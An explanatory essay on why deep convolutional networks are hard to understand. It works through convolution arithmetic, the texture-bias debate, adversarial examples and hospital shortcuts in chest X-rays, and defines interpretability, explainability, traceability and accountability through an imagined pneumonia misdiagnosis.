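# The Black-Box Problem in Deep Convolutional Networks: Interpretability, Explainability, Traceability and Accountability

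## What a convolutional network computes, and four questions people ask of it

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that takes in an image as a grid of numbers, slides small learned filters over it in successive layers, and turns the results into a prediction, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Researchers developed the idea in the 1980s, borrowing loosely from the visual cortex of animals. In 2012 a CNN named AlexNet beat every earlier method in the ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) dates the deep learning revolution from that result. CNNs have since spread to medicine and many other fields.

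A CNN can be a black box even to the people who build it. They see what goes in and what comes out, and can read every number inside, but may still be unable to tell how the network arrives at its answers. (Other people may face a black box because of trade secrecy or a lack of training.) This problem has led to four demands that people often confuse, namely interpretability, explainability, traceability and accountability. Judging any of them requires knowing what the network does with an image. The individual steps are easy to follow, since nearly all of them are multiplication and addition.

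### One filter on one patch of pixels

Take a patch of a grey image, four pixels high and five wide, with brightness running from 0 for black to 9 for white. A bright vertical band crosses it, as a rib might:

```
1   1   8   8   2
1   1   8   8   2
1   2   8   8   2
2   1   8   8   2
```

A filter is a smaller grid of numbers, which engineers call weights. Here is one with three rows and three columns:

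```
-1   0   1
-1   0   1
-1   0   1
```

Lay the filter over the top left corner of the patch, multiply each weight by the pixel under it, and add up the nine products. The left column gives −1 −1 −1 = −3, the middle column gives nothing, the right column gives 8 + 8 + 8 = 24, and the total is 21. Now move the filter one pixel to the right. Its left column covers 1, 1 and 2, its right column covers three 8s, and the total is 20. One more step puts the 8s on the left and the 2s on the right, for −24 + 6 = −18. Go down a row, do the same again, and the result is a new grid:

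```
21   20   -18
20   20   -18
```

This operation is called a convolution, although mathematicians call it cross-correlation and use "convolution" for the version that flips the filter first. The flip makes no important difference here because training sets the weights either way. A 3×3 filter fits into the patch in only 2×3 positions, so the new grid is smaller than the patch. Designers usually add a border of zeros around the input so that the output is the same size as the input.

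The numbers are high where brightness rises from left to right and negative where it falls. The network then adds the filter's bias, a constant that is zero in this example, to each number. Next it applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

```
21   20   0
20   20   0
```

ReLU has removed the right-hand edge of the band from the output. A filter with the opposite signs would have kept that edge and lost the left one, which is one reason a network needs many filters. The network also needs ReLU, or some other nonlinear function, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. Without one, a stack of a hundred convolutions could compute only what a single linear operation could.

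### From one filter to a whole network

One filter's output across the whole image is a channel. When people speak of a "neuron" or "unit" in a CNN they usually mean one channel, and that is how the word works here. A layer applies many filters to the same input and stacks the resulting channels. In the next layer each filter has depth as well as height and width, because it covers a 3×3 window in every channel below it at once. For an output channel k at position (i, j),

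y(i, j, k) = ReLU( b(k) + Σ w(u, v, c, k) · x(i+u, j+v, c) ),

where the sum runs over the nine window positions (u, v) and over all input channels c.

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes a network, usually called VGG, built almost entirely from these parts. Its input is a 224×224-pixel colour photograph with three channels (red, green and blue). The first layer has 64 filters, and the number of channels doubles at intervals until it reaches 512. Max-pooling between groups of layers keeps only the largest number in each 2×2 block, which halves the height and width. Pooling the left-hand block of the worked example would leave a single 21, which shows that there is an edge in that area but not exactly where it is.

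Numbers in deeper layers depend on larger regions of the input. A number in the second 3×3 layer depends on a 5×5 region, and one in the third depends on a 7×7 region. Simonyan and Zisserman point out that three 3×3 layers with C channels throughout need 27C² weights, compared with 49C² for a single layer of 7×7 filters, and apply ReLU three times instead of once.

After five rounds of pooling, the 224×224 grid has shrunk to 7×7, with 512 channels. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, and the last produces one score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores s into positive numbers that add up to one, p(k) = exp(s(k)) / Σ exp(s(j)). The class with the highest number is the prediction.

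None of this is hard to follow for one filter. The trouble is how many there are. A layer that goes from 64 channels to 128 with 3×3 filters needs 3 × 3 × 64 × 128 = 73,728 weights, plus 128 biases. VGG has such a layer, early on, and it is one of the small ones:

| Layer of the 16-layer VGG network | Weights |
|---|---|
| 3×3 filters, 3 to 64 channels | 1,728 |
| 3×3 filters, 64 to 128 channels | 73,728 |
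| 3×3 filters, 512 to 512 channels | 2,359,296 |
| First fully connected layer, 25,088 to 4,096 numbers | 102,760,448 |

The whole network has 138 million parameters, about three quarters of them in that one fully connected layer. The number of weights understates the computation, because a convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position. The layer with 73,728 weights runs over a grid of 112×112 positions, so it performs about 925 million multiplications for a single photograph. Later designs dropped the huge fully connected layers but are still large. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) puts ResNet, a popular successor, at about 50 million learned parameters and 10 billion operations per image, in roughly 100 layers of 64 to 2,048 channels each.

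### Training

The edge filter above was picked by hand as an example, but nobody chooses the weights in a real network, which typically start as small random numbers. Its builders run the network on images whose correct labels they know and compute a loss, commonly −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. This loss is near zero when p is near one and grows without limit as p falls toward zero. An algorithm called backpropagation computes how the loss L would change if each weight w moved slightly, and gradient descent then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss: w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. The process repeats with the next batch of images. Simonyan and Zisserman ran 370,000 such steps, with 256 images in each, on a training set of 1.3 million photographs. Training one network took them two to three weeks on four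 graphics processors.

The loss depends only on the labels, and no term in it favours filters that a person could name. Designers do not attend to single filters either. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), they have moved from thinking about individual neurons to whole layers, and now often to repeating blocks of layers.

### Where CNNs stand in 2026

CNNs are no longer the default for the largest general-purpose vision models. In radiology they are still the most widely used design, as the review *Clinical AI in Radiology* reports. The rival is the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and, in every layer, lets each patch's numbers draw on those of all the others, near or far. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes transformers as having begun to overtake CNNs as the favoured choice, and offers a modernised CNN, ConvNeXt, that could compete with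 them. A year later the verdict in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) was that no strong evidence showed pretrained transformers to be better in a fair comparison. ("Pretrained" means trained first on a large general collection of images and only then on the task in hand.)

Even so, the big models moved to transformers. DINOv3, the general vision model that Siméoni and colleagues built at Meta, is a transformer with 7 billion parameters. They also trained ConvNeXt networks to reproduce its output on devices with limited resources. On a 512×512 image, the CNN with 89 million parameters needs 81 billion operations, while the transformer with 86 million needs 216 billion. Part of the reason is that the computation needed to compare patches grows with the square of their number, which *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) gives as an argument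 against running plain transformers on small devices.

Whether a CNN or a transformer is more accurate depends on the task. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) trained one of each on 2.1 million three-dimensional scans (CT, MRI and PET) and tested them on 108 tasks. The CNN did better at outlining organs and finding lesions. The transformer was better at classifying whole scans, retrieving similar ones and drafting reports, though an older convolutional model matched its average classification score (0.749 against 0.748).

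Some results look much worse for transformers but deserve suspicion. In *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?*, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained 64 networks from scratch to pick out trees and judge their distance. Convolutional and hybrid designs dominated the top of the ranking, and three of the four plain transformers failed outright. But transformers rely heavily on pretraining, which these networks lacked. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining might change the ranking, and *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) warns more generally that comparisons which ignore pretraining can wrongly favour CNNs.

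Running a CNN on chest X-rays is an ordinary choice for a hospital in 2026, and there is a better test of CNNs for this use. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) compared ConvNeXt, a CNN, with a transformer of similar size on 816,183 images from seven collections. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random one who does not. With the same pretraining and 512×512 images, the CNN scored slightly higher on most of the adult collections, including 82.3 against 81.3 percent on one and 82.7 against 82.5 percent on another. The two models tied at 88.5 percent on a third adult collection, and there was no significant difference between them in children.

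### A wrong answer at an imagined hospital

Suppose that a hospital does so. One real precedent is CheXNet, a CNN trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. *LungX* (2025) describes it as among the first systems to match expert accuracy in detecting pneumonia. Harsy and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,400 approved AI algorithms in medicine, over three quarters of them for radiology. The imagined hospital bought its system from a company that trained the network on X-rays from other hospitals and has updated it twice since the sale. The system supports the radiologist's reading and does not replace anyone. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* notes that such tools generally have this supporting role.

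One night a patient comes in short of breath. The network's two final scores are 1.2 for pneumonia and −0.3 for no pneumonia, softmax turns them into 0.82 and 0.18, and the screen shows "pneumonia, 0.82". The doctor on duty was undecided, goes along with it and prescribes antibiotics. Two days later further tests establish that the patient has heart failure, which had let fluid into the lungs, and never had pneumonia. No part of the system broke down. Every multiplication was correct, and the answer was wrong. (Nor did 0.82 promise that 82 in 100 such patients would be ill. Softmax makes numbers add up to one, and that alone does not make them reliable as probabilities.)

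The hospital's engineer has to decide whether to leave the system switched on, and asks how the model works, both for this patient and for later ones. The company could give the engineer every weight. Gilpin and colleagues would count that as a perfectly complete explanation, but the engineer would understand little more about how the model works. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works from the model itself.

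The patient has a narrower question: why did the network give this answer for my X-ray? An account of that one X-ray might answer it, perhaps by pointing to the part of the image that raised the score, without a general theory of the network. Explainability is the capacity to give a person reasons for a particular output, whether or not the model itself is understandable.

The investigator wants to trace this answer back to its origins. Traceability is the existence of records that link an output to the model version, data, design choices and requirements behind it. The investigator may need to find out whether the second update was already running that night, whose X-rays were used in training, who labelled them, and whether anyone ever required the system to tell pneumonia from heart failure. All of this can be answered without understanding a single filter, provided that somebody kept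 the files.

The last question is who must answer for what happened. The doctor can blame what the screen showed, the hospital can blame the company, and the company can cite a manual that says a doctor must check every result. Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, that can question the actor, judge it and impose consequences.

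Authors do not use these words consistently. Gilpin and colleagues observe that "interpretability" and "explainability" have been used as synonyms, and they argue for separating the two, but their distinction differs from the one above. They hold that an explainable model is interpretable by default, while an interpretable model need not be explainable. Under the definitions above, an explainable model need not be interpretable either, because someone could give the patient sound reasons for one output of a network that nobody understands as a whole. "Interpretability" alone has several rival definitions. From here on, each of the four words has only the meaning defined above, even where a source uses another word for the same thing.

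## Why deep convolutional networks are hard to understand

A system that one person understands can be a black box to another. In *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) say the black-box problem occurs when patients or the people caring for them cannot understand why a system reached its decision, because they do not understand the system. The owner may be hiding how the system works, the patients or carers may lack the training to follow it, or it may be too large or complex for anyone to follow. The sociologist Jenna Burrell drew the same division in 2016, and it matters because each obstacle needs a different remedy.

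The imagined hospital faces all of them. The company keeps its weights secret, though a contract or a court could force it to publish them. The doctor on duty has never studied neural networks, and a course would help. But the company's own engineers have the weights and have studied neural networks, and they still cannot tell why the network gave that X-ray a score of 0.82 for pneumonia.

Publishing a network's weights removes secrecy but not the other obstacles to understanding it. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN whose details are public. Anyone can download its 25,557,032 parameters from the software library PyTorch as a 97.8-megabyte file, and PyTorch's *resnet50* page links to the recipe that produced them. Plenty of people have the skills to study the network, yet researchers have argued since 2018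 about whether it recognises objects by their shape or by their texture.

The remaining opacity is of two kinds, a distinction Hatherley and colleagues take from the researcher Anders Søgaard. A network has inference opacity when experts who inspect it cannot explain, in general, why an input leads to a particular output. It has training opacity when they cannot explain how the training data led to its weights. A network can have one kind without the other. Anyone could work out by hand what a network with only two weights does with an input, but gradient descent might have reached those weights through thousands of small steps, each dependent on the images that came before. Nobody could tell by looking at the weights why one of them is 0.7. A complete log would let someone replay the training run, but watching 370,000 steps would not explain much.

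The engineer and the patient are both up against inference opacity, and it has several causes.

### Four billion multiplications

Kaiming He and colleagues report that ResNet-50 takes 3.8 billion operations to process one image, each a multiplication followed by an addition. PyTorch lists 4.09 billion for its slightly altered version. A person doing one operation a second, day and night, would need 120 years for the original and 130 for the PyTorch version. They would then have 1,000 class scores for a single photograph, but would be no closer to knowing why one class scored highest.

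Hatherley and colleagues attribute inference opacity to the model having more parameters than a person can hold in short-term memory. This explanation is incomplete, because people understand many large things through a short description. For example, running one 3×3 edge filter over a grey photograph of 12 million pixels takes about 108 million multiplications, but they can all be summarised by saying that the filter marks places where brightness rises from left to right. Size prevents understanding only when no such summary is available. Whether ResNet-50 has one depends on how its parts work together and what they respond to.

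### Why the parts cannot be studied one at a time

Suppose a neuron computes 3a − 2b, where a and b are the outputs of two neurons below it, and then applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. On an image where a = 2 and b = 1, the neuron outputs 4, and raising the first weight from 3 to 4 increases the output to 6. On another image, a is still 2 but b is 5. The sum is then −4 with the original weight and −2 with the raised weight, so the output is zero either way. The same weight change adds 2 to the output on one image and nothing on the other, even though a is 2 on both.

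In a single weighted sum, a weight's effect depends only on the number it multiplies. Even if the sum had a million terms, too many to hold in mind at once, a person could pick out one term and find its contribution. In a CNN, the contribution also depends on which other neurons are active. For any one image, each ReLU either passes its number on or blocks it, and once that pattern and the max-pooling choices are fixed, the network amounts to one big weighted sum. The pattern, and therefore the sum, changes from image to image. The first layer of ResNet-50 alone applies ReLU to 64 × 112 × 112 = 802,816 numbers.

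The design of ResNet-50 adds to the difficulty. Its layers form 16 blocks, and each block adds its input to its layers' output, in the basic form y = F(x) + x. A signal can therefore go through a block or around it, which makes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 routes from the first block to the last.

Interaction undermines the usual way of understanding something large, which is to study the parts separately and add up the findings.

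### Many sets of weights for one behaviour

The value of a single weight, such as 0.3, means nothing in isolation, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. An engineer who worked out what every weight does would have explained only one of those sets. In a network like VGG, swapping two filters in a 64-filter layer, along with the matching weights in the next layer, leaves the network's output unchanged, and those 64 filters can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways. Doubling all the weights and the bias that feed a neuron and halving every weight that multiplies its output also changes no predictions, since ReLU(2x) = 2·ReLU(x).

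Retraining a network from a new random start changes its weights much more thoroughly than reordering does. Yet Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, cite earlier findings that, for many designs and tasks, such retrained networks end up with very similar boundaries between the classes. A finding about what one network does may therefore well hold for its retrained copy. But anyone trying to read a network's reasons off its weights may have to start again after retraining, as the engineer at the imagined hospital could have had to after each of the company's two updates.

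Changing the training procedure can also change a network's behaviour. PyTorch offers two sets of weights for the same ResNet-50 architecture, each trained differently. One classifies 76.1 percent of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly and the other 80.9 percent. Comparing the weights one by one would not reveal what the more accurate network does differently.

### Texture or shape?

People would probably describe a CNN with the words they use for pictures, such as edges, ears and wheels. For years the standard account of CNNs also used these terms, with early layers responding to edges, later layers to parts, and the last ones to whole objects. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this account.

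Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The shapes and textures came from 16 everyday categories. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose a category, and four CNNs classified the same images. ResNet-50 classified the cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9 percent for people, 22.1 percent for ResNet-50 and 17.2 percent for VGG.

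Part of the explanation seems to be that classifying ImageNet photographs does not require recognizing shape. A network limited to 9×9-pixel patches had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0 percent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9 percent for the full ResNet-50. When Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, its share of shape answers rose to 81 percent. The preference for texture thus came from the training images, and the convolutional design did not force it.

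This result shaped how people thought about CNNs for years, but later work has weakened it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the texture in the repainted images filled the background as well as the object, which gave it more area than the shape, and that it often carried bits of outline and colour. They also object that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

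Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of putting two kinds in conflict. They smoothed away fine texture with a filter that preserves edges, or cut the image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3×3 grid breaks up the overall shape, and a 6×6 grid breaks up local shapes too. The table gives the resulting accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on intact images.

| | Texture smoothed | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle |
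|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 97 | 76 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 83 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 94 | 62 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a modern CNN | 93 | 95 | 65 |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on captioned images | 95 | 96 | 76 |

By these figures, the old ResNet-50 depended mostly on local shape, and newer models are much closer to people. But the treatments were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues measured that smoothing at almost the same setting left 52 percent of the texture in an image, while the 6×6 shuffle left 18 percent of the shape. A network that relied on texture could therefore still have used much of it. Burgert and colleagues also acknowledge that the newer models may have been trained on images with pieces missing, which would have helped prepare them for a shuffling test.

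Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further faults in the original images, many of which are hard to recognise. When ordinary CNNs could choose any class, they named the shape correctly in 4 percent of cases and the texture in 21 percent, and people's answers about the textures agreed only weakly with one another. A ratio also doesn't show how well a network does at either task, since a network that gets 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures has the same score as one that gets 80 and 20. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old images but 0.49 on a new set of 6,000 cleaner images that show shape and texture separately, where 0.5 means no preference. The new figure might depend on which classes Kim and colleagues picked, ten with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures.

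Most evidence on current models suggests that they rely more on shape than on texture. On the new images, Kim and colleagues found a clear shape preference in OpenCLIP and in DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested 25 vision transformers and found that the internal numbers of most of them separate an object from its background, even after random textures have replaced the real ones. Models trained to recognise objects tended to do worse. The test shows whether shape information is present inside a model, but not whether the model uses it to classify. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), however, reports that standard vision encoders still rely mostly on texture, though it tested them on images that set shape against texture in much the way that Burgert and Kim criticise.

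The strong claim made in 2018, that CNNs inherently classify images by texture, has not held up. It is less clear what they rely on in chest X-rays. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical images, shuffling pieces of the images generally hurt performance less than it did with everyday photographs, while removing colour hurt it more in most datasets. The colour result does not apply to X-rays, which have no colour. The engineer at the hospital could not determine what the hospital's network relies on from studies of everyday photographs, and would have to run such tests on the network itself.

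### Patterns that people cannot see

CNNs also use some features that, unlike texture, people cannot see. The main evidence for these features is adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the network's answer.

A simplified example shows how this is possible. In it, the score is a weighted sum of the 50,176 pixels in a grey 224×224 image, with brightness from 0 to 1 and every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Each pixel is made lighter or darker by 1/255, whichever raises the score. This change is far too small to see, but it raises the score by 50,176 × 0.01 / 255, or about 1.97, which is more than the 1.5 gap between the two scores for the patient's X-ray. A real CNN is more complicated than a weighted sum, but it behaves like one for small enough changes.

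Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that such changes exploit something real in the data. They treat a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robust if it remains useful after an adversary has made the worst small change δ that the rules allow:

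E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Features can be useful without being robust. Ordinary training makes no distinction between them, because its loss depends only on the labels.

The researchers took photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and picked a new class for each at random. They altered each photograph imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned it to the new class, then labelled it with that class. A picture labelled "cat" might still look exactly like a dog, and to a person the whole collection would seem mislabelled. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3 percent correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. In a harsher version, they derived the new label from the old one by a fixed rule, so that everything visible pointed to the wrong answer.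 The network trained on those images still got 43.7 percent right. In both versions, the network learned a good part of the task from the imperceptible patterns alone.

Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions in 2026 and again got networks that worked on ordinary photographs. They also found that the theory doesn't cover every attack. Some attacks use real patterns in the data, but others, which they call bugs, work only on one particular trained network and fail on copies retrained from other random starts. After a flip, crop or slight rotation, ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95 percent of the time, while 86 percent of those built not to transfer went back to the true one. Weak attacks often relied on bugs, and stronger ones mostly on real patterns. Retrained networks that agree on normal images can therefore still be fooled by different altered images. These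 experiments used ResNets on small images, and the proportions could be different in a large transformer.

Researchers still disagree about the deeper cause, as Gorton and Lewis (2025) note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They propose that networks are easy to fool because they store more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap. In their experiments, adversarial training, which means training on images altered to fool the network, also reduced the overlap. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests a reason that fits the older theory. Adversarial training makes the network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer to store. In an artificial data set where the non-robust features were known in advance, the network dropped exactly those features.

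Ilyas and colleagues conclude that if a CNN uses patterns people cannot see, an explanation in terms of features like ears and tails leaves out part of what the network does, and making the explanation look more natural only hides the omission. In their view, the remedy has to start with how the network is trained.

### A hospital's signature in an X-ray

A feature may also be clearly visible but unrelated to the task. Such a feature is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data for reasons that will not hold elsewhere. In a well-known medical example, *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai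 X-rays and 1.2 percent of the NIH X-rays.

Researchers trained a CNN to tell where an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9 percent of the time for both Mount Sinai and the NIH. That ability is dangerous in a pneumonia detector because the source of an X-ray can predict the diagnosis. In the pooled images from these two sources, roughly nine in ten pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, compared with one in five of the other X-rays. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without regard to the lungs, therefore reaches an AUROC of 0.861, which would look respectable.

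The CNN that Zech and colleagues trained to find pneumonia in the pooled images scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The hospital's signature may not have caused the whole drop, since patients and labelling practices also differ between hospitals. Performance fell significantly at outside hospitals in only three of the five comparisons.

Variation between scanners remains one of two main obstacles to using machine-learning models in clinics, according to *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* (Missaoui, Saadaoui et al., 2026), a review of cancer imaging. The other is that clinicians cannot tell what a model's decisions rest on. Older methods relied on measurements that experts had defined by hand, and these also shifted with scanner settings. But researchers could check each measurement separately, and they found that measurements of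 shape were generally more stable than those of texture. They cannot do the same with a CNN, because it has no predefined list of measurements to check.

The company's network could have learned something similar. Very ill patients often have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, and if many of those in the training data had pneumonia, signs of the portable machine would have raised the pneumonia score. They would also have raised it for a patient with heart failure who was too breathless to stand. No weight in the file is labelled "portable machine", so the engineer would do better to test the network, as Zech and colleagues did, on X-rays for which the suspected rule gives the wrong answer.

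## What interpretability means

The engineer at the imagined hospital wants to understand how the network works. That sounds like a single request, but a model that is clear in one way may be obscure in another. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers kept calling models interpretable without explaining what they meant, and separated three senses of the word:

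- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind a prediction.
- Decomposability: every part of the model, meaning each input, parameter and calculation, has an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will arrive at a unique solution.

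Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but the limits of human thought limit how much its meaning can vary. Working through ResNet-50 by hand would take 120 years, which is clearly not a reasonable time.

Algorithmic transparency is roughly the absence of training opacity. It mostly helps people who retrain a model on new data, as the company did twice, and adds little to anyone's understanding of the trained model.

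### Four hard cases

Researchers commonly treat linear models and decision trees as interpretable and neural networks as black boxes. Lipton disputes this, and in some cases a model is interpretable in one sense but not in another.

Suppose a linear model, which is a weighted sum of its inputs, estimates the risk of pneumonia from 10,000 entries in a patient's medical record. At one multiplication and addition per second, a person could compute one prediction in just under three hours, but could not hold the whole model in mind, so it fails simulatability in the strict sense. It passes decomposability, because each weight shows how much the score changes when one entry rises by one unit. However, Lipton notes that the weight on a flu vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether other inputs record old age or a weak immune system. The model is also algorithmically transparent,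 because if there are more patients than inputs and no input merely repeats others, there is one best set of weights and standard methods find it.

A small neural network might have twelve neurons. Eleven each combine five measurements, such as temperature and breathing rate, and the twelfth combines their results. The network has 66 weights, so a person can work out a prediction in about a minute. But one neuron might compute something like 0.8 × temperature − 0.3 × age + 0.5 × heart rate, a quantity doctors have no name for. Training from a different random start could also produce different weights. The small network is therefore easier to simulate than the big linear model, but its parts are harder to interpret and the outcome of its training is less predictable.

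A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, each depending on the previous answer. A full tree with 20 levels of questions has more than a million endpoints, but a prediction for any one patient takes only 20 questions. Lipton suggests that simulatability may therefore have two versions, one based on the size of the whole model and one based on the computation needed for a single prediction. Being able to follow a single prediction might satisfy the patient, but the engineer would need to understand the whole tree.

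Even the 20 questions can mislead because, according to *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), the path through a tree can contain any number of redundant features. For example, a tree might check for fever first and low oxygen second, and predict pneumonia for everyone with low oxygen. The path for a feverish patient with low oxygen includes both facts, although the fever did not affect the prediction.

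The last case is a linear model with three anonymised inputs: score = 0.4·V1 − 1.2·V2 + 0.7·V3. A person could easily simulate it, and its training is well understood, but nobody can tell what it bases its answers on. This can happen in practice. Lipton points out that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks, which work from raw data.

| Model | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
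|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10,000 named inputs | No | Yes | Yes, with enough data |
| Network of 12 neurons | Yes | Inputs only | No |
| Tree with 20 levels | One path, not the whole | Yes | Partly |
| Linear, 3 anonymous inputs | Yes | No | Yes |
| ResNet-50 | No | Doubtful | No |

The tree gets "partly" because each step of the usual training method is easy to follow, but a small change in the data can produce a different tree. ResNet-50 gets "doubtful" because neurons and parameters often do not correspond to meaningful roles, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*.

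The table separates categories more strictly than everyday use does. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) agrees that people can interpret a model's parts without understanding the whole. But a model with many parts can be hard to interpret even if each part is clear, and the survey considers deep trees and linear models with hundreds of features and complex interactions not very interpretable.

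### Understandable to whom?

Whether a model is understandable also depends on who is looking at it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms, and they expect what counts as understandable to vary with the person and the task. A doctor at the bedside has little time, while a scientist may spend days on a model. An expert may prefer a larger model that confirms familiar facts to a smaller, more opaque one. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) likewise recommends asking to whom a system is interpretable, and groups people by their role in the system.

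Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three ways to measure interpretability. The most direct is to test real users on the real task, such as measuring how well a tree fewer than four levels deep helps doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. A cheaper option is to give laypeople a simplified task, such as predicting the model's answer. The cheapest is to count some property of the model, such as the number of levels in a tree, without involving people. They think counting is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the count matters. Simulatability, as used in the table, is a count of this kind.

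Some authors also treat interpretability as passive and explainability as active. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) describes interpretability as how far a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as any action or procedure intended to clarify how the model works. A short decision tree makes sense as it stands, whereas someone has to run a separate method to get a heatmap from a CNN. The distinction is useful but is not applied consistently. The same paper also defines interpretability as an ability to explain, which sounds active.

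### Krishnan's case against the word

The philosopher Maya Krishnan drew a more radical conclusion from this confusion in *Against Interpretability* (2020). Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, discuss the argument, as does Pederferri (2022), in the *State of AI Ethics Report*. It goes roughly like this:

1. "Interpretability" has no clear meaning, and engineers have no clear way to implement it.
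2. People mostly want it for the sake of something else, such as justifying the use of a model, finding discrimination, or combining a model's output with human judgement.
3. They can describe each of those goals without mentioning interpretability.
4. There may be other ways to reach them.

Krishnan argues that people should directly pursue the goals that interpretability is meant to serve, by whatever means work, rather than require interpretability for its own sake. But in a passage quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Krishnan concedes that the paper makes no decisive case for abandoning the concept.

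The argument is somewhat convincing in the hospital example. If the goal is to keep the network from mistaking heart failure for pneumonia, the engineer can run it on X-rays from several hundred patients with heart failure and count the errors without understanding any of its filters.

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, disputes the first premise, arguing that "interpretability" covers several things but that each of them is clear. In a linear model, the same change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so a person who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at every point. With a tree, a person can't infer the model's behaviour for one group of patients from its behaviour for another, so they have to start from how the tree divides patients up. Räz compares this to mathematics, where different theorems need different methods of proof but the standards for checking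 a proof are clear.

Räz also identifies four factors that make a model harder to understand: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated responses to single inputs, and more complicated interactions between inputs. Deep networks have all four. Because reducing one factor can increase another, Räz doubts that they can be combined into a single score. Without such a score, it would make little sense for a regulator to require 80 percent interpretability, though it could still limit a decision tree to ten questions.

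Another reply is to define interpretability relative to a person. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls a model interpretable for a stakeholder if that stakeholder can understand it to a sufficient degree. "Sufficient" is vague until someone states a purpose. For the engineer, it might mean being able to predict which kinds of patient the network will misjudge, which can be tested. This makes the term usable, but it also moves towards Krishnan's position, because the term's meaning now depends mostly on the purpose.

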